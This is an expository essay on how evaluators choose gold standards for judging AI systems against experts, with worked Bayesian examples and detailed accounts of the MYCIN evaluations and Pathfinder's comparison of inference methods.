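# Choosing gold standards for judging AI systems against experts

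## What a gold standard is and how experts supply one

A gold standard, or reference standard, is the set of answers against which an evaluator scores a system's answers. The answer key to a school exam is a gold standard that hardly anyone doubts, but many of the questions people ask AI systems have no key. For example, a program might name a disease based on a description of a tissue sample before anyone has confirmed which disease the patient has. To judge the program's answer in such cases, evaluators commonly ask an expert the same question and see how closely the two answers agree.

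In medicine, a gold standard is usually defined as the "best available method" for establishing whether a patient has the condition in question (Mermel, 2021, *Evaluation of artificial intelligence on a reference standard based on subjective interpretation*). AI researchers tend to call the same thing ground truth. Despite its name, a gold standard can contain mistakes, because it only has to be the best method available.

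### Outcomes, mechanical checks and opinions

An outcome standard is taken from what turned out to be the case, so sometimes an evaluator only has to wait for it. In early October 2026, Hurricane Isaias was moving towards the US Gulf Coast. Conventional models, which calculate a storm's path from the physics of the atmosphere, at first forecast a track towards southeastern Louisiana, while Google DeepMind's AI model forecast landfall on the western Florida Panhandle, as Meszaros (2026) reported in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*. The storm came ashore near Destin, Florida. Lowry (2026), in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*, adds that three days ahead DeepMind's model predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours, while the two main physics-based systems predicted it a day or more too late.

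An outcome standard also involves some judgement, though much less than a diagnosis does, because someone has to record what happened. According to its *Forecast Verification* page, the National Hurricane Center scores its forecasts against a "best track", its own estimate of the storm's position and wind speed every six hours, which its staff work out afterwards from all the data they have. A forecast's error is the distance over the earth's surface between the predicted position and the best-track position at that hour. The center leaves out any forecast for a time when the storm was no longer a tropical or subtropical cyclone.

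In mathematics, a computer can check every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic working with the company's AI model Claude, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines long. A day later, after several independently written checking programs had accepted it, the communities behind Lean and its shared library, Mathlib, certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). No one had to follow the argument to certify it, but people did have to establish what it proved. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted Mathlib's formal statement of the hypothesis, and two separate tools confirmed that the proof was of exactly that statement.

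A mechanical check of a proof settles whether the formal statement follows, but a person has to judge whether it is the right statement. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use the language. In a passage from the post that theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on Mastodon, the blogger counted around 38 theorems out of 290 where the accompanying code did not state the paper's main result. For example, one paper claims a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a corollary from the same paper.

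Sometimes no outcome or check is available to confirm a diagnosis, so the evaluator turns to expert opinion. Miller (2002), in the editorial *Reference Standards in Evaluating System Performance*, imagines a case with four findings: fever, joint pain, a skin rash and abdominal pain. A computer has generated the case from its stored profile of lupus, an autoimmune disease, but a panel of experts given the same findings decides that Lyme disease is the best diagnosis. Miller argues that a truly expert opinion would be that the findings don't establish any diagnosis, and that people rarely say so when consulted as experts. A weakness particular to expert standards is that experts asked for an answer may give one that the evidence doesn't support.

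Miller therefore wants evaluators to look for an outcome standard before they ask anyone's opinion. George Hripcsak and Adam Wilcox, to whom the editorial responds, were less hopeful of finding one. They pointed out that nobody would need the system if correct answers were easy to obtain.

### What experts can do in an evaluation

*Reference standards, judges, and comparison subjects* (Hripcsak and Wilcox, 2002) distinguishes three jobs that evaluators had often grouped together as "comparison with experts". An expert can write the reference answers, judge the system's answers, or take the same test as the system, and each job calls for a different study design.

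Experts who write the reference answers do the system's task themselves, and the evaluator combines their responses into a standard. The evaluator can then score any number of systems against it, including future ones. The score measures agreement with those experts. It cannot show that a system is better than they are, because every case in which the system is right and the experts are wrong counts against the system. Questions with several good answers are also a problem, because a sensible treatment that no expert listed gets no credit. These limits support Mermel's advice that evaluators drop words like "accuracy" and report agreement when the comparison falls short of a proper reference standard.

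Experts can also act as judges, grading the system's answers on a scale such as "optimal", "acceptable" and "inadequate", without needing a list of correct answers. These grades are called expert ratings. They suit treatment advice, where two doctors can recommend different drugs and both be right. But the ratings apply only to the answers the judges read, so a new version of the system needs a new round of judging. Judges may also approve a plausible answer that they would never have given unprompted. This is a form of anchoring, in which seeing an answer influences the answer a person then gives. Judges who know that a computer wrote an answer may also grade it more harshly or more leniently than they would a colleague's.

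An expert who takes the test alongside the system is a comparison subject. A program's score of 70% on a set of hard cases looks mediocre on its own, but better if specialists score 65% on the same test. Only this third design lets an evaluator judge whether a score is good enough by human measure. But as Miller notes, it requires an existing standard against which to grade both the program and the people. If that standard came from other experts with the same training, the human candidates have an advantage, because they will share some of its habits and mistakes.

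Miller also asks that all three designs compare how people perform with and without the system. A doctor who consults a program can ignore its bad suggestions, and a score for the program alone does not account for this.

### Turning several opinions into one standard

A single expert can be tired or idiosyncratic, so evaluators usually ask more than one. They then have to do something about the disagreements.

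The simplest method is to count the experts' votes. *Assessing multiple-choice question quality in internal medicine* compared three language models with human experts. Three evaluators rated examination questions independently, and any rating that at least two of them shared became the standard. If all three differed, the researchers took the lowest rating to avoid overstating how demanding the question was. This rule is reasonable and easy to reproduce, but when all three differed, the researchers chose a rating that most of their experts had not given.

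The same researchers rejected the Delphi method, developed at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s, in which experts answer in rounds and may revise their answers after seeing a summary of the group's. They wanted to compare the models' output with independent judgements, and a Delphi panel's judgements would have been influenced by the group.

Negotiation is nonetheless common in medicine. When no error-free test exists, a group of experts may review all of a patient's test results together and agree on a final diagnosis. A systematic review of such studies, *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research*, found that the practice was frequent and that guidance on how to do it was lacking. Unlike voting, discussion lets one member point out something the others missed. But it also gives the most senior or most stubborn member extra influence, which the record doesn't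 show because the panel appears unanimous.

Adjudication limits further review to the cases on which experts disagree. Two or more experts answer separately, and where they differ, a senior colleague decides or the group works through the dispute by a fixed procedure. Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues (2019) studied a structured version for assigning stretches of sleep recordings to sleep stages, with 36 experts and 4,543 disputed cases. The factors they examined affected both whether experts disagreed at first and whether they could later settle the disagreement, but in different ways. The adjudication also significantly changed measurements that bear on treatment. No scheme of this kind catches a mistake that all the first readers share, because they don't disagree and the case never goes to adjudication.

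The last option is to leave the disagreement unsettled. Welty, Paritosh and Aroyo (2019), in *Metrology for AI*, treat a set of human judgements as a measuring instrument with limited precision. Their example is WordSim-353, a set of 353 word pairs that 13 or more people rated for similarity from 0 to 10. Researchers usually keep only the mean rating for each pair, but a mean of 5 can come from a group that all answered 5 or from a group split between 0 and 10. An evaluator who keeps every rating, or at least the spread, can tell these cases apart, and can also see when the gap between two systems is too small for the instrument to detect. Harrell's *Adjudication and Statistical Efficiency* gives similar advice for clinical studies. It recommends having as many committee members as feasible, keeping them as independent as possible, and being honest about their disagreements.

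For a case like Miller's four findings, the spread of the experts' answers looks like a better standard than the majority vote. Suppose six experts out of ten choose Lyme disease and four choose lupus. Under a majority vote, Lyme disease counts as the only correct answer, and a program that was certain of it would score higher than one that gave it 60%. But a panel's split is not the same as a probability, because ten experts who are each 60% sure of Lyme disease will all vote for it.

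### One patient and three standards

Even a single expert can supply more than one standard, and an invented case shows how much they can differ. A patient has a swollen lymph node, and the only two possible explanations are an ordinary infection and lymphoma, a cancer of the lymphatic system. The doctor believes that 10% of such patients have lymphoma. This is the prior probability, the degree of belief before any further evidence. The patient then reports night sweats, which the doctor would expect in 80% of patients with lymphoma and 20% of those with an infection. These two figures are likelihoods, the probabilities of the finding given each disease.

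Bayes' theorem combines them. Of 1,000 such patients, 100 have a lymphoma and 80 of those have night sweats. The other 900 have an infection, and 180 of them have night sweats. So 80 of the 260 patients with night sweats have a lymphoma:

P(lymphoma | sweats) = (0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.08 / 0.26 ≈ 0.31

The result, 31%, is the posterior probability, which is the probability of lymphoma after taking the finding into account. The same calculation is sometimes easier in odds. The prior odds are 1 to 9, and the finding is four times as likely with lymphoma as without it, so the posterior odds are 4 to 9.

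The evaluator asks the doctor how likely a lymphoma is, and the doctor, struck by the night sweats, says 70%. This unaided answer, based on the same information that the programs had, is the descriptive standard. The evaluator then shows the doctor the answers of the two programs being tested, 65% from X and 30% from Y. The doctor thinks again about how rare lymphomas are and says 40%, which is the informed standard. The normative standard is 31%, the answer that follows from the rules of probability, whatever the doctor first thought. The names "descriptive" and "informed" come from Heckerman's *An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods*, a 1988 paper that went online in 2013.

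| Standard | Probability of lymphoma | Error of X (65%) | Error of Y (30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | 70% | 5 points | 40 points |
| Informed | 40% | 25 points | 10 points |
| Normative | 31% | 34 points | 1 point |

X does much better than Y on the top row and worse on the other two, although neither program has changed. A program does well against the descriptive standard by matching the doctor's judgments, including the mistaken ones. The informed standard may have removed a mistake, or the doctor may only have moved towards Y's number, and we can't tell which from the 40% figure alone.

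The normative standard also rests on the doctor's three figures, though it seems the safest. If Y applies Bayes' theorem to those figures, its near-perfect score was certain before the test began. Heckerman objected that building a standard on the principles of one method under test would bias the results in that method's favour. If the true prior is 2%, the right answer is about 8%. Y and the standard then share the same error, and Y loses no marks for it.

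### Good decisions and good outcomes

Suppose a biopsy shows that the patient had an infection. An outcome standard, in the simple form that Heckerman describes in *Probabilistic Similarity Networks* (2019), gives the established diagnosis a probability of 1, so lymphoma gets 0. A program that had answered 1% would now score better than both X and Y, even though 31% was a good answer given what was known before the biopsy.

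What the doctor should have done depends on the stakes as well as the probability. Decision theorists express the stakes as utilities, numbers for how good or bad each result would be. Suppose a biopsy has a utility of −10 whatever it finds, sending home a patient with a lymphoma has a utility of −100, and sending home a patient with an infection has a utility of 0. The expected utility of a choice is the sum of each possible result's utility multiplied by its probability. With a 0.31 probability of lymphoma, sending the patient home has an expected utility of 0.31 × −100, or −31. The biopsy is the better choice at −10, though about seven in ten such patients will turn out not to have needed it.

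Heckerman defines a good decision as one that fits what the decision maker knows and wants, and a good outcome as one the decision maker is glad of. In any single case, luck can give a good decision a bad outcome, or a bad decision a good one. A doctor who sends all these patients home will look right seven times in ten. Over a hundred patients, however, that doctor's decisions lead to a total loss of about 3,100 units, against 1,000 for the colleague who orders biopsies, so judging by outcomes does identify the better doctor if there are enough cases. Heckerman's reason for basing standards on good decisions was that making them consistently is the best way to get good outcomes in the long run.

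Utilities also change which errors matter. With these costs, a biopsy is worthwhile whenever the probability of lymphoma is above 10%. Program X's answer of 65% is 34 points from the normative answer but still leads to the right choice, a biopsy. An answer of 5% would be only 26 points away, but it would lead to sending the patient home without a biopsy, which would raise the expected cost by 21 units.

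## MYCIN: infectious disease specialists as judges

Researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN in the 1970s to advise doctors on treating serious infections. It first covered bacteremia (bacteria in the blood) and later meningitis (inflammation of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord). The program asked the doctor questions about the patient, worked out which organisms might be responsible, and recommended drugs and doses. Its knowledge consisted of if-then rules obtained from specialists, about 400 of them by around 1977, when Cohen, the project's principal investigator, reported on its progress. The rules had certainty factors, numbers indicating how strongly the evidence supported a conclusion.

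MYCIN's advice was hard to grade because doctors often have to start treatment before the laboratory has identified the organism. A good prescription at that point covers the likely organisms without using toxic or unnecessary drugs, and specialists balance those aims differently. The team tested MYCIN three times in the 1970s and designed each new test to fix flaws in the previous one.

### Why the team turned down outcome standards

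*The Problem of Evaluation*, the team's own account of the three studies, explains why the team didn't judge MYCIN by which organism the laboratory isolated or by whether the patient recovered. The team saw no sense in calling the program wrong if it recommended drugs against four plausible bacteria and the laboratory then found a fifth, so rare that even the experts on the case didn't expect it. Recovery is an even less reliable guide, since some patients die of an overwhelming infection despite the best available care and others improve on the wrong antibiotic. A patient also receives only one course of treatment, so nobody can observe how the same patient would have done on a different one.

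Rare organisms and lucky recoveries would matter less over hundreds of cases, but the three MYCIN studies had only 15, 15 and 10. The team therefore judged MYCIN's correctness by its agreement with the experts, and accepted that MYCIN would get credit for matching an expert's mistake.

### Two studies of blood infections

In the first study, reported in his 1974 dissertation, Edward Shortliffe asked five faculty members and fellows (qualified doctors training in a specialty) in Stanford's infectious diseases division to review 15 bacteremia cases. Each evaluator ran the first case through MYCIN in person, then read printouts of the program's questions and advice for the other 14. They graded MYCIN's conclusions about whether a patient needed treatment, which organisms were significant, and what those organisms were, as well as its choice of drugs.

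MYCIN's approval rating was just under 75%. The team found this encouraging but low for an expert program, and did not know what a human specialist would have scored. The evaluators complained that a printout of questions gave them no feel for the patient. They also knew that the advice came from a computer, and seemed to hold it to a different, perhaps stricter, standard than a colleague's advice. Critics added that all five evaluators worked in the same place as MYCIN's developers.

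For the second study, which began in January 1976, the team recruited five evaluators from Stanford and five from other centers, and paid them a small fee. Project staff took consecutive patients with positive blood cultures until they had 15 suitable cases. Each evaluator received a clinical summary and wrote down a diagnosis and prescription before reading MYCIN's. The team could now measure how often the program chose the same drugs as an expert and how often the expert would accept its choice.

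Cohen reported the results when nine of the ten evaluators had returned their forms. MYCIN did well at deciding whether to treat at all. In four cases it judged the organism to be a contaminant, and the experts agreed in 33 of 36 ratings. Its prescriptions were identical to an expert's in 12% of comparisons, and either identical or acceptable in 75%. The 12% is less poor than it looks, because any two experts chose identical drugs only 35% of the time, but MYCIN still matched the experts much less often than they matched each other.

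Nobody could tell whether the same was true of acceptable alternatives, because the team hadn't asked the experts to rate each other's prescriptions. Cohen recognized the problem. According to the report, the program "can never be expected to reach 100%" because experts vary, and the ideal question would be whether experts approve of MYCIN's answers at least as often as they approve of each other's. Answering it would have required a second round of questionnaires, and some evaluators had already taken more than a year on the first.

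The team also failed when it tried to separate prescribing from diagnosis. On the form, it asked the experts to choose drugs for the organisms MYCIN had named, whatever they thought of that list. Their inconsistent answers suggested that they couldn't put their own diagnoses aside, and the team threw the data out.

The evaluators still knew they were grading a computer. One objected that the computer lacked "an adequate sense of how sick this patient is" and that a judge would have to see the patient. The objection about seeing the patient applies equally to a specialist who reads the same summary.

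### Two approval figures and a home advantage

The second study's published figure, 90.9% approval by Stanford standards, probably differs from the "about 75%" in *The Problem of Evaluation* because the two count different things. Nine experts each rated MYCIN's 11 prescriptions, and Cohen's 75% is a share of those 99 ratings. A majority of the experts accepted ten of the 11 prescriptions, which is 90.9%.

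Majority voting raises any reasonably good score in this way. Suppose that each of five judges has a 75% chance of accepting a prescription, independently of the others. The chance that at least three accept it is about 90%. With nine judges, the chance that a majority accept it is about 95%. The score rises even though the prescriptions are no better, because the majority outvotes the judges who object.

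*The Problem of Evaluation* does not separate the judges' approval of MYCIN's drug choices from their approval of its overall performance. It reports majority approval in about 75% of cases and says the team wanted at least 90% before releasing MYCIN for clinical use. In Cohen's preliminary figures, MYCIN's drug choices had already reached that target, but a majority of judges rated its overall performance good or excellent in only nine of the 15 cases.

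The phrase "by Stanford standards" raises a separate problem because prescribing habits and bacteria both vary by region. A drug that kills the strains in one city's hospitals may fail against those in another's. A program with Stanford rules would probably agree with Stanford evaluators more often than with outsiders. Some of that extra agreement is deserved, because the advice suits Stanford's patients, and some only reflects local custom. Local evaluators are likely to credit the program for both, while outside evaluators may mark it down for both.

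The second study is a weak test of this home advantage, even though it had five evaluators from Stanford and five from elsewhere. Cohen's figures pool the two groups. The groups also differed in rank. The Stanford evaluators were clinical fellows, while the outsiders were nationally recognized authorities, including the chiefs of infectious disease at hospitals in Wisconsin and Tennessee. A gap between the groups could come from seniority as easily as from where they worked.

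Language models also have trouble with local standards. *GP or ChatGPT?* compared six models with four general practitioners on 24 written cases. According to *Recent advancements in artificial intelligence applications for the mitigation of antimicrobial resistance*, a review that covers the study, the standard was the national prescribing guidelines of Ireland, the UK, the US and Norway. The models scored 92–100% on diagnosis but followed the national guidelines less reliably, especially Norway's.

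### The blinded meningitis study

The third study, *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979), mixed MYCIN's prescriptions with human ones and concealed who had written which. A physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult meningitis cases from the records of a county hospital affiliated with Stanford. They included at least one tuberculous, one fungal, one viral and one bacterial infection. MYCIN, five Stanford faculty members, a fellow, a resident (a more junior hospital doctor) and a medical student each prescribed for every case from a written summary. The tenth prescription for each case was the one the patient had received.

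The judges were eight specialists from other institutions who had all published on managing meningitis. They received the prescriptions in random order and in a uniform format, and didn't know that one prescriber was a program. For each case they wrote their own recommendation, then graded each of the ten prescriptions as equivalent to it, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable. Each specialist graded 100 prescriptions, for a total of 800 judgments.

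| Prescriber | Ratings of equivalent or acceptable (of 80) | Cases accepted by a majority (of 10) | Cases with a treatable organism left uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty member 1 | 62.5% | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty member 2 | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Fellow | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty member 3 | 57.5% | 4 | 0 |
| Treating doctors | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty member 4 | 55% | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
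| Faculty member 5 | 42.5% | 3 | 0 |
| Student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN came first with 65%, against an average of 55.5% for the five faculty members and 30% for the student. A statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the judges rated all ten prescribers equally (p < 0.01), but the student's low score would contribute heavily to that result. MYCIN beat the best faculty member by two ratings out of 80. The safest reading is that MYCIN performed about as well as the Stanford specialists and clearly better than a student. The student came last and the resident near the bottom, which is some evidence that the judges' ratings measured skill.

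Yu and colleagues also checked which prescriptions would have worked against the organism the laboratory later identified. MYCIN, three faculty members and the treating doctors tied for first on this outcome standard, each covering every treatable organism. The outcome results and the judges' ratings differ most for faculty member 5, who was one of those three but won less approval than the resident. Faculty member 1, whom the judges ranked second, missed one treatable organism.

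The tie arises partly because the outcome standard does not penalize unnecessary drugs, so a doctor who prescribed every available antibiotic would score very well. The treating doctors gave two or three drugs in eight of the cases, and in six of those, one drug or none would have been enough.

The judges could object to too few drugs as well as too many. MYCIN failed to win a majority in three cases, and it had prescribed penicillin in each. In a case of meningococcal meningitis, four judges also chose penicillin, while the other four wanted to add chloramphenicol until the organism was known. In the other two cases, most judges preferred a combination of two drugs. Penicillin would have covered the organism in all three cases, but the judges were grading a decision made before anyone knew the organism, when prescribing only penicillin could still have been too narrow.

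The outcome standard can expose a mistake the judges share. Five of the seven failures to cover an organism involved a case of tuberculous meningitis, for which prescribers chose ineffective drugs or none. In one case MYCIN prescribed drugs against tuberculosis, and two of the eight judges marked them unacceptable. If that was the same patient, as seems likely, the right treatment would have lost its majority if two more of the judges had rejected it.

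### How far the judges agreed

In 1979 Reed Letsinger, a graduate student in the group, reviewed the 800 judgments, and *The Problem of Evaluation* includes the results. In 15 judgments a specialist rejected a treatment identical to their own recommendation, and in 22 a specialist graded identical treatments for the same patient differently. These 37 inconsistencies make up 4.6% of the data. The judges were supposed to ignore the doses shown on the forms when grading the choice of drug, but it appears that they sometimes didn't.

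The judges disagreed with each other far more often. Letsinger counted a prescription as undecided if three, four or five of the eight judges accepted it, because neither side then had a two-thirds majority. Of the 100 prescriptions, 53 were undecided. On average, two judges agreed on 59.1% of prescriptions. Two people who accepted prescriptions at random at the judges' overall rate of 53.5% would already agree about 50% of the time.

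Such disagreement hides real differences in skill. Suppose Doctor A always prescribes well and Doctor B prescribes well half the time. Eight perfect judges rating ten cases would give A 80 approvals and B 40. If each judge instead accepts a good prescription 70% of the time and a bad one 30% of the time, two judges agree on 58% of prescriptions (0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58), close to the real figure. A now gets about 56 approvals and B still gets about 40, so the gap shrinks from 40 to 16. With only ten cases, chance could easily hide a smaller difference, such as one between MYCIN and a good faculty member.

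In this example even Doctor A, who never makes a mistake, scores only 70%. More generally, a prescriber can expect to average 90% approval only if two judges agree on that prescriber's work at least 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82). Letsinger found that agreement varied little between prescribers, so none of the ten came near that level. Majority voting did not help as it had with the blood infections, because no prescriber won a majority in more than seven of the ten cases.

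A ceiling of this kind depends on the cases and on what the prescribers propose. Yu and colleagues deliberately chose hard cases, and thought that routine ones would have produced more consensus. *The Problem of Evaluation* therefore goes too far in saying that MYCIN's 75% beats what Stanford faculty could generally achieve. The 75% comes from bacteremia cases, and the faculty were rated on meningitis cases. *The Problem of Evaluation* also says that faculty members received 70–80% at best, but the highest faculty score in the published results is 62.5%.

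Letsinger looked for a pattern in the judges' disagreement that the team might be able to correct for. Differences in how strict the judges were explained almost none of it (a rank correlation of 0.04). There were slight signs of rival schools of thought, but these were too weak to explain much. The disagreement wasn't concentrated in a few cases either, so dropping the worst ones would not have solved the problem.

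The best estimate of the ceiling comes from the judges' grades of each other's recommendations. The ten prescribers had proposed only 4.2 different treatments per case on average, so a judge's own recommendation usually matched one that the other seven judges had already graded. Letsinger could score 71 of the 80 recommendations this way. The judges averaged 69.9%, and half of them scored higher than the best of the ten prescribers. To meet a 90% target, MYCIN therefore needed far more approval than leading specialists received from their peers.

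Even 69.9% may be too high. The form asked the judges to write down their own treatment on the first page before turning to the ten prescriptions, but nothing stopped them from looking ahead. The team suspected that the list had jogged some judges' memories, which is help the Stanford doctors didn't have. The team wanted unaided answers as a descriptive standard, but if the list did help, some of the answers were closer to an informed standard.

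The same question about a ceiling arises when language models give this kind of advice. The review *Large Language Models in Infectious Diseases* covers 12 studies of antibiotic decisions, in which the models agreed with specialists about 50% of the time on average. It is hard to tell whether 50% is poor without knowing how often specialists agree with each other on the same cases. One of the studies offers a more useful comparison. On 84 blood culture cases, 13% of the models' recommendations were harmful or inadequate, compared with 4% of the experts'.

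### What blinding removes and what it leaves

Blinding prevented the judges from marking MYCIN down, or up, for being a computer. The three studies don't show how much this mattered, because the disease, the cases and the judges changed when blinding was introduced. MYCIN's score fell from about 75% to 65% once the judges no longer knew the advice came from a computer, whereas removing a prejudice against computers would be expected to raise it. To isolate the effect of blinding, the team would have had to give the same advice to two similar groups of judges and tell only one group where it came from.

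Recruiting the judges from outside Stanford removed the home advantage, at least from the comparison between MYCIN and the faculty, because both reflected Stanford practice and outsiders graded both. The gap between the faculty's 55.5% and the judges' 69.9% is harder to interpret. Three of the five faculty members would have qualified for the panel on their records, so a large difference in skill seems unlikely. The team's explanation was that the judges could look ahead. Alternatively, the outsiders may have marked Stanford's doctors down for local habits, in which case MYCIN probably lost marks for the same reason.

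Blinding also doesn't correct for training that MYCIN's developers share with its judges. According to Yu and colleagues, MYCIN's meningitis rules came from the experience of infectious disease specialists, published series of cases, the records of three hospitals, and recent journal articles. The judges had qualified for the panel by publishing in the same field. The assessment of one case even depended on a combination of drugs, low-dose amphotericin B with flucytosine, that only recent issues of specialty journals recommended at the time. Rules that follow those journals will tend to please judges who write for them. The program deserves credit for this if the journals are right, but if they are wrong, the program and its judges make the same mistake. Blinding doesn't help then, because the judges recognize and approve the treatment itself. In this study, only the comparison with the organisms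 the laboratory eventually found could have revealed such a mistake.

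## Pathfinder's three inference methods

Pathfinder was a 1980s program for diagnosing lymph node diseases. A pathologist examined a tissue sample under the microscope and entered its features, such as how much of it was follicles (round clusters of immune cells). The program then displayed a ranked list of possible diseases and suggested which features to check next. The version that Heckerman tested in 1988 covered 51 diseases, 27 of them lymphomas. It could use over 100 microscopic features and more than 30 clinical and laboratory ones.

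Pathfinder was meant to help general pathologists, who examine tissue from every part of the body and find lymph nodes especially hard. *Toward Normative Expert Systems* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani, 1992) cites a study of almost 9,000 malignant lymphomas in which the specialists agreed with one another but had to change as many as 65% of the general pathologists' diagnoses for certain diseases. A hospital can send a difficult case to a specialist, but this takes time and money, and a surgeon whose patient is under anesthesia may be unable to wait.

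The project began in 1983 as a collaboration between Stanford and the University of Southern California (USC). Heckerman recalls in his memoir *Heckerthoughts* (2023) that Bharat Nathwani, a USC pathologist, had brought the idea to Edward Shortliffe, the creator of MYCIN, and several of Shortliffe's students. The first version used strict logical rules and could not represent uncertainty. It also asked its questions in a fixed order, and many of them were irrelevant to the diseases still under consideration.

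Four specialists had to agree on definitions of words such as "rare" before anyone could attach useful numbers to them. One expert called Sternberg-Reed cells, the giant cells typical of Hodgkin's disease, "rare" if a section of four square centimeters contained one to five of them. Another set the upper limit at ten.

### Does the method matter?

AI researchers in the mid-1980s disagreed about how a program should handle uncertainty. Many thought probability theory impractical for large problems and used alternatives such as MYCIN's certainty factors. Heckerman reports that at each of the first three American Association for Artificial Intelligence workshops on uncertainty, someone argued that the choice of inference method has no significant effect on the performance of large, real-world systems. Henrion (1986), in *Should we use Probability in Uncertain Inference Systems*, listed the same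 claim as the last of nine objections to probability and called for systematic comparisons to test it.

An earlier finding may have made the claim plausible. Doyle (1983), in *Methodological Simplicity in Expert System Construction*, mentions experiments in which expert systems performed about as well with altered numbers. But even if small errors in a program's numbers barely affect its performance, that performance can still depend heavily on how the program combines the numbers.

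Pathfinder first combined evidence using a method loosely derived from the Dempster-Shafer theory of belief. Nathwani, who had supplied the program's medical knowledge, was satisfied with its diagnoses. While he was running test cases, the Pathfinder team switched to a method based on Bayes' theorem without telling him. After several cases he exclaimed, "What did you do to the program? This is fantastic!"

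Nathwani didn't know about the switch, so he can't have been pleased just because he expected an improvement. But the trial was informal, and a run of easier cases could also have pleased him. His verdict also measured how well the program agreed with him, which is how Heckerman and colleagues define diagnostic accuracy. He had been content with the old method until he saw a better one, so an expert's approval of a single system may be weak evidence of how good it is.

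### One set of numbers for all three methods

Heckerman later compared three methods formally, and all of them started from the same assessments by Nathwani. These were a prior probability for each disease and a likelihood for every combination of disease and finding. (In the early informal work, the team had treated all the diseases as equally common.)

Doctors generally find it easier to estimate a likelihood, the probability of a finding given a disease, than the probability of a disease given a finding. According to an explanation that Heckerman and colleagues credit to Henrion, the likelihood is a stable property of the disease, but the reverse probability also depends on how common competing diseases are.

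Because all three methods started from the same numbers, any difference in the answers had to come from the methods. But the comparison wasn't quite neutral, because simple Bayes uses likelihoods directly, while the team had to calculate the quantities for the other two methods from them. Nathwani found the likelihood ratios of the odds-likelihood method much harder to estimate directly, and Heckerman suggested repeating the comparison with an expert willing to estimate them.

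All three methods also assume that the patient has exactly one of the listed diseases. *Update on the Pathfinder Project* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani, 1989) defends this assumption for lymph nodes, where coexisting diseases almost always occupy different nodes or different parts of the same node.

In a small example of how the methods work, diseases A, B and C each have a prior probability of 1/3. The pathologist makes five findings, each of which occurs in 80% of patients with A, 60% of those with B and 20% of those with C.

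### Simple Bayes

The simple Bayes method multiplies the prior probability of a disease by the likelihood of every finding. It then divides by the total for all the diseases, so that the results add up to 1:

P(d | f1, …, fn) = P(d) × P(f1 | d) × … × P(fn | d) / (sum of the same product over all diseases)

The principle is Bayes' theorem, with the added assumption that the findings are independent given the disease. For example, once we know that a patient has disease B, seeing one finding doesn't change the chance of seeing another.

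The equal priors cancel in the example, which leaves 0.8⁵ = 0.32768 for A, 0.6⁵ = 0.07776 for B and 0.2⁵ = 0.00032 for C. Dividing each by their sum, 0.40576, gives 0.81 for A, 0.19 for B and 0.001 for C.

The team knew the assumption was inaccurate. In certain diseases, abundant follicles make it much more likely that the sinuses (channels) between them are partly or completely destroyed. The team merged features in the obvious cases. For example, it combined the size and distribution of necrosis (dead tissue) into one feature with four possible values.

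If some findings still depend on each other, simple Bayes counts the same evidence more than once. Suppose four of the five findings in the example always appear together, so they amount to one. The pathologist then has only two independent findings, and the correct probabilities are 0.62, 0.35 and 0.04. Simple Bayes would still give A a probability of 0.81, which is too high.

Multiplication also means that a single probability of zero rules out a disease, whatever the other findings. Nathwani at first gave a probability of zero to many findings that were merely unusual. *Probabilistic Similarity Networks* reports that in preliminary evaluations, Pathfinder misdiagnosed over 10% of cases because one of these zeros had eliminated the correct disease. Nathwani later reassessed all the likelihoods, paying closer attention to unlikely events.

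### Odds-likelihood updating

The odds-likelihood method treats each disease as a separate yes-or-no question. It starts from the prior odds and multiplies them by one likelihood ratio for each finding:

P(d | f1, …, fn) / P(not d | f1, …, fn) = P(d) / P(not d) × P(f1 | d) / P(f1 | not d) × … × P(fn | d) / P(fn | not d)

Its principle is that a finding changes the odds of a disease by a fixed factor, whatever else the pathologist has seen. The ratio requires P(f | not d), the probability of the finding in patients who have some other disease, which follows from Nathwani's numbers:

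P(f | not d) = (P(f) − P(f | d) × P(d)) / (1 − P(d))

Here P(f) is the average of the likelihoods, weighted by the priors. Heckerman's paper mistakenly prints P(f) instead of 1 − P(d) as the denominator. The printed fraction equals P(not d | f), the probability that the patient doesn't have the disease given the finding. This is probably a misprint, since a later example uses the correct ratios.

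In the example, P(f) is (0.8 + 0.6 + 0.2) / 3 = 0.533. For A, P(f | not A) is (0.533 − 0.267) / 0.667 = 0.4, the average of the likelihoods for B and C. The prior odds of each disease are 1 to 2, or 0.5.

| Disease | Likelihood with the disease | Likelihood without it | Ratio | Ratio⁵ | Posterior odds | Probability | Renormalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 | 32 | 16 | 0.941 | 0.63 |
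| B | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 2.488 | 1.244 | 0.554 | 0.37 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.286 | 0.0019 | 0.00095 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

The probabilities in the second-to-last column add up to about 1.50, which is impossible if the patient has exactly one disease. The method therefore divides each by that total.

The excess comes from the additional assumption that the findings are also independent among patients who do not have the disease. In the example, half of the patients without A have B and half have C. Those with one finding are more likely to have B than C, and are therefore more likely to have a second finding. Two given findings occur together in 20% of the patients without A (the average of 0.6² and 0.2²), whereas independence would imply 0.4², or 16%.

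Johnson (1985) proved in *Independence and Bayesian Updating Methods* that, with more than two mutually exclusive and exhaustive diseases, the two assumptions can both hold only if at most one finding affects the probability of any given disease. Johnson considered independence given the disease a reasonable approximation in many cases, but independence given its absence much less plausible. In Pathfinder many findings bear on each disease, so the method's assumptions are inconsistent with the probabilities it uses.

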